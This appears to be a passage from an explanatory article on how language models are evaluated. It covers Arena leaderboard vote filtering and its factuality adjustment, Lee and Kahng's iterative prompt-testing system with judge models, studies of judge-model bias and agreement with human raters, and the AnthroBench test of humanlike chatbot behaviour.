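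Arena has also removed some low-quality votes. Since July 2025 it has limited how many times the most repeated prompts count, which filters out about 10% of votes. Since September 2025 it has also excluded people whose voting patterns look arbitrary. The first change deals with exact repeats but may miss reworded versions of the strawberry question. The second should catch someone who always clicks the left-hand answer, but probably not an otherwise careful person who picks a random winner between two greetings.

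The overall ranking still changes with the mix of prompts. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. These chats contain longer and harder prompts and more coding, so a model that is good at coding could gain points without improving.

Arena first addressed the gap between preference and correctness in August 2024, when it introduced style control. This method estimates how much length and formatting sway voters and adjusts the scores to compensate. It reduces the advantage of long, well-formatted answers, but it does not check whether the answers are true.

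In July 2026, Arena began to assess truth more directly. It takes a sample of comparisons, extracts claims that can be checked on the web, and has AI search agents estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The answer with the higher average likelihood wins the factual comparison. If only one answer makes checkable claims, it loses when they are false and ties when they are true, so a model can't gain by adding facts or lose by making no checkable claims. Arena then fits its scores to both kinds of result, weighting votes at 75% and factual comparisons at 25%.

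Arena found only a weak correlation between a model's preference score and its factual score, which supports Jung and colleagues' point that votes are a poor measure of correctness. As the weight on facts rises, the scores of OpenAI's and xAI's models rise or stay level, while those of Anthropic's and Google's fall or stay level. The choice of weight can therefore affect which model leads, just as the choice of topics can. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), visitors can't change the 25% weight, and the adjustment is off unless they select it. The adjustment covers only claims that can be checked online, so it will probably miss many errors in calculations with a user's own numbers, such as the discount on an order.

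Fact-checking can't settle political disputes either. Arena's system skips opinions, such as the claim that a president is doing a good job. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposes a different way to handle disagreement between voters. Its method chooses the top models so that no large group of users would prefer any one excluded model to all the chosen ones. In simulations with LMArena data, the standard Bradley–Terry ranking sometimes failed this requirement, and the new method came much closer to meeting it.

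## How people and judge models share the work of evaluation

A bank that has picked a model still has to write a prompt instruction, also called a system prompt, to tell its customer-service chatbot how to behave. Lee and Kahng interviewed five people who build such applications and found that they revised their instructions constantly but relied mostly on intuition to test them. In one team, three developers together tried about 100 questions and adopted the instruction if the answers looked good. Another team could do a proper human review only about once a month.

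Lee and Kahng see this as a leftover from older machine learning, when retraining a model was slow and developers fixed the test set in advance. Changing a prompt instruction takes seconds. They argue that the test set should grow as the prompt changes, with every failure becoming a permanent test case and every revision tested on all the cases saved so far.

### A banking chatbot in five steps

Their example is a chatbot that should answer questions about finance and politely turn away everything else.

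| Step | What the models do | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a hard case | Write a question about managing a credit score while applying for jobs. The chatbot declines it as an employment question. | Marks the refusal as incorrect |
| 2. Give a rationale | Suggest two reasons why the refusal was wrong | Picks one or writes another: credit score questions deserve an answer even when they mention jobs |
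| 3. Test the rationale | Write three similar questions and answer them | Labels the answers and, if necessary, rewords the rationale |
| 4. Revise the instruction | Draft a new line about credit scores | Accepts, edits or rejects it |
| 5. Rerun all saved cases | Answer every case again and give each answer a first rating | Overrides ratings that are wrong |

The third step checks whether the chatbot has a general problem or only failed on one question. The fifth guards against a fix that breaks something else. For example, a new line about credit scores might lead the chatbot to help with a job application because the customer mentioned a credit score in passing.

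In step five, a judge model gives the first ratings, using a prompt that includes cases the user has already labeled. The screen shows the old and new answers side by side, with an accuracy bar for each version of the instruction. Darker parts of the bar show the user's labels and lighter parts show the judge model's, so the user can see how much of the accuracy figure comes from ratings that no person has checked.

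The person makes the final decision at every step, but the models choose most of the cases the person sees. Some participants in the later user study found these cases too similar. If the models never generate a type of failure, it will be missing from the test set unless someone adds it by hand.

### What the simulation and the user study found

Lee and Kahng first tested parts of the system on content moderation, without real users. They simulated users with four sets of fixed rules, which they call personas, because having a language model play the user would have meant using models to validate models. The personas decided which comments on a student forum or restaurant review site were problematic. One rejects all profanity and insults, while another tolerates harsh language but not threats or extreme hate speech. A language model still sorted the comments into the categories that the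 rules refer to, and it matched human labels 89% of the time.

About 64% of the system's hard cases exposed a failure, compared with 50% when a model was simply told to make the chatbot fail and 3% when it wrote typical comments. One revision then raised accuracy on 20 real comments from 0.403 to 0.502, but only to 0.428 without the rationale and similar cases. In a separate run of eight revisions, accuracy peaked at 0.591 and then leveled off.

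These gains start from a low base. Each comment is either acceptable or problematic, so random guessing would average 0.5 accuracy. An instruction that misclassifies four in ten comments is not ready for use, although these comments were hard because Lee and Kahng had picked eight of the 20 for being borderline.

Sixteen students in South Korea then spent ten minutes writing moderation instructions with the full system and ten minutes with a basic editor. After each session, they labeled 20 real comments according to their own policy, and the researchers compared these labels with the decisions of a model that followed the student's final instruction. They measured agreement by F1, which combines precision (lowered by wrongly flagged comments) and recall (lowered by missed ones) into a score from 0 to 1.

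| Average per participant | Full system | Basic editor | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with own labels (F1) | 0.69 | 0.56 | yes (p = 0.024) |
| Cases in the test set | 14.2 | 7.9 | yes (p < 0.001) |
| Outputs changed, out of 20 | 4.25 | 3.25 | no |
| Words in the instruction | 111 | 81 | yes (p < 0.001) |

The full system didn't clearly lead to more changes in the model's decisions, but the resulting decisions matched participants' wishes better. The larger test sets are less impressive, because the system wrote most of the cases. The share of cases that exposed a failure at some point is more telling, at 52% compared with 27% in the basic editor.

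The basic editor could not generate cases, explore similar ones or suggest revisions, so the study can't show which of these features helped. A model that only suggested better wording might have produced much of the gain. The participants were students with some training in AI, working on an invented platform. A bank's compliance team would have weeks instead of ten minutes, and might build a good test set without help.

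Participants labeled the 20 comments after the full system had suggested rationales to them, so some may have adopted the model's criteria. That would raise the F1 score without bringing the instruction closer to what they originally wanted. Having them label the comments before the session as well would have shown how much their views changed.

The study also gives little information about the judge model. In moderation, once a person has labeled a comment as problematic, that label stays correct for every later version of the instruction, so simple software could do the checking. But a banking chatbot writes a new answer each time, so a person or a model has to read it. Lee and Kahng don't report how often the judge model's first ratings were right.

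### The trouble with correcting a first rating

Kahng's view of judge models has to be inferred from how he uses them. He has them judge first because they are fast and cheap, and people then check the results by reading answers in LLM Comparator, reviewing a sample of labels in the LMArena study, or overriding ratings. Lee and Kahng call automated judgments a "double-edged sword". One of their participants worried that some users would "give up on thinking for themselves and just automate it".

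Laura Dietz, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, criticizes this kind of design in an undated essay, *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* She argues that people tend to approve the machine's score when they see it first. If their corrections then serve as examples for the judge model, those examples include the model's own errors, now approved by a person.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect by having 410 people tag themes in community conversations, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The majority's tags overlapped with 40% of GPT-4's when people worked without suggestions, and with 81% to 87% when they had them. The suggestions did not save time. When the researchers used the assisted tags as the correct answers, GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its tags hadn't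 changed.

Those participants were paid to apply somebody else's categories, and a developer with a firm policy may be harder to sway. Lee and Kahng's users also label their first failures before any judge model has rated them, so the examples given to the judge are at least partly independent of the judge's ratings. But people often work out their policy while labeling, which researchers call criteria drift. A user whose standards have changed may still have old labels in the judge's prompt, and the judge will then apply a policy the user has abandoned.

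A simple safeguard would be to hide the judge's ratings for a random sample of answers until the person has rated them. This would give an unbiased estimate of the judge's accuracy while still sparing the person most of the work.

### How accurate judge models are now

Newer judge models show some well-known faults less often. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five judge models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Swapping the order of the two answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would explain, compared with 37 and 21 for two models from 2024. On a varied set of user questions, the newer judges chose the answer labeled better 72% to 80% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-4o. Some of those labels may be wrong, so the judges' true accuracy could be higher.

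Judge models still have other faults. On mathematics and science questions, the same five judges chose the clearer of two correct answers 94% to 98% of the time. The rate fell to between 77% and 84% when the researchers padded an answer or rewrote it in an emotional tone. The rewriting may have made some answers less clear, in which case the judges were right to mark them down.

Judges' bias toward longer answers has partly reversed. All five judges were biased against better answers that had been padded, whereas the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that, among slightly older models, most preferred longer answers but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), judges that also handle images still favored longer answers and their own outputs. A developer therefore can't assume that a length correction designed for one judge will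 suit another.

Agreement with people varies just as much by task:

- In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge model looked for violations of set rules in chatbot answers. It agreed with individual people 86.7% of the time, and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time.
- In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 was too generous, with a false positive rate of 43%. Its agreement with the human majority, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.40. One added sentence asking for caution raised this to 0.48, and switching to GPT-5.5 raised it to 0.59. Experts reached 0.72 with each other.

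Fitting a judge to a person's labels can also make it seem more accurate than it is. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) adjusted a judge prompt on 540 labeled examples, using a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's agreement with people was 0.56 on those examples but only 0.35 on new ones, while a Kimi model given the same prompt scored 0.71 on both. Lee and Kahng's judge also learns from the user's labels, and from far fewer of them, so its accuracy on the cases it has seen would be a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones.

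Lee and Kahng suggest that future tools could show how confident the judge is. Lukassen and colleagues mainly study a kind of judge called a typed decision model, which makes this easy because it returns a probability for each verdict instead of writing text. In most of their tests, irrelevant changes flipped 30% of the verdicts given with less than 60% confidence but only 3% of those above 90%. People could concentrate on the low-confidence verdicts, and the judge's typical cost would be 37 times lower than that of the 2026 language models. They would still miss some errors, because giving the better answer an emotional tone or a made-up citation flipped even confident verdicts.

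### When a judge model can do most of the rating

The strongest evidence for replacing human raters comes from *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026). The test takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge model's label and measures how well the three labels now agree. It allows disagreement to grow by a tenth. For example, if people's agreement is 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, their disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall by 0.04, to 0.56. The judge passes if there is 95% confidence that agreement stays above that limit.

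Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets when its prompt included labeled examples, as the prompt in Lee and Kahng's system does. But across all 18 models, only 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs passed under the default prompt, and the pass rate was the same when the prompt included examples. In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement went up, which suggests the judge was a better choice than one more person from the same pool.

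Whether a judge passed depended heavily on the task. Every judge passed on one set of texts, but none passed on a set about loneliness, where people's agreement was 0.90 and the best judge lowered it to 0.61. A pass also means little if people barely agree with each other. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, and at least five of their datasets fall below that, mostly ones about the quality of generated images, video or speech.

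About 100 items are often enough for the test, so a team could collect 300 human judgments (three per item) and, if the judge model passes, leave thousands more items to it. This works when several people share a standard, but it doesn't help a developer who is still writing a policy alone, since there are no other raters to compare with.

A judge that fails such a test may still be useful if its errors are predictable. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) had a cheap judge score five systems' answers to 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, and obtained more expensive reference ratings for a small share of the answers. They used these ratings to estimate the reference rating each judge score usually corresponds to, then converted the remaining scores. With reference ratings for 5% of the data, the method ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time at a fourteenth of the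 cost. Without the conversion, the 95% confidence intervals missed the true value in all 50 runs.

They also checked whether the conversion still held for each new system, and found that it failed for one they had deliberately made unhelpful. But the reference ratings came from GPT-5 rather than people, so the experiment shows only that a cheap model can replace an expensive one. People are less consistent than GPT-5, so matching their judgments would probably take more reference ratings.

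*The RAT* (2026) reports a less favorable result. Adding up to 5,000 judge ratings to 200 human-labeled samples could not substitute for even a modest amount of human work, because the judge passed too many bad results. Correcting for such errors requires knowing how common they are. If people have labeled 100 answers as bad and the judge passed 40 of them, the true rate at which it passes bad answers could be about 30% to 50%, and more judge ratings won't narrow that range.

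*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a compromise in which people rate a planned sample and an LLM judge rates everything. The aim is to estimate human ratings, and the judge's ratings make that estimate more precise. This fits Kahng's practice better than replacing human raters entirely, but it weakens the case for having a person review every judge rating. For a stable task with a well-tested judge, a few hundred careful human ratings may be more useful than thousands of quick approvals.

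### An evaluation that runs without people

Kahng has worked on a test that runs without human supervision. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) presents AnthroBench, which measures how often chatbots act as if they were human, for example by claiming a childhood or expressing empathy. The paper appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. Kahng is the fifth of its ten authors, so it is a weaker guide to his views than the papers from his lab.

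AnthroBench tracks 14 behaviors. For nine of them, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening exchange, so single-question tests would miss many of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro plays the user in 960 conversations of five exchanges each, on subjects such as social anxiety or planning a trip. Three judge models from different companies then check every reply for 13 of the behaviors, and software counts the last one, first-person pronouns. Each judge rates each behavior three times, and its most common verdict is used. A behavior counts as present if at least two of the three judges find it. This takes 561,600 ratings per chatbot, far more than would be practical to collect from people.

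The four chatbots tested, all from 2024, behaved similarly. They most often tried to build a relationship with the user, and each affirmed the user's feelings or opinions in more than half of its messages. When the researchers used other models to simulate the user with two of the chatbots, the ranking of the broad types of behavior stayed the same.

Thirty-seven professional raters labeled a sample of 924 exchanges to check the judge models, with three raters on each exchange. The judges generally agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but for some behaviors the raters' own agreement was barely above chance. On empathy, the raters agreed only 56% of the time, with an alpha of 0.11. On explicit mentions of a friendship or romance with the user, they agreed 96% of the time, but alpha was only 0.10 because nearly every label was "absent", so they would have agreed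 almost as often by chance.

The researchers then had 1,101 people chat with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. They instructed one version to show many of the behaviors and the other to avoid them. People rated the first version more humanlike, 4.00 versus 3.25 on a five-point scale. This experiment is a better check than agreement between raters because it tests whether the behaviors affect people who use chatbots.

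The two versions differed greatly, however. One was told that it was sentient and had a body, while the other was told not to use even the word "I". The result supports the 14 behaviors as a group, but a developer who wants to know whether making a chatbot slightly less empathetic would make it seem less human would need an experiment that changes only empathy.
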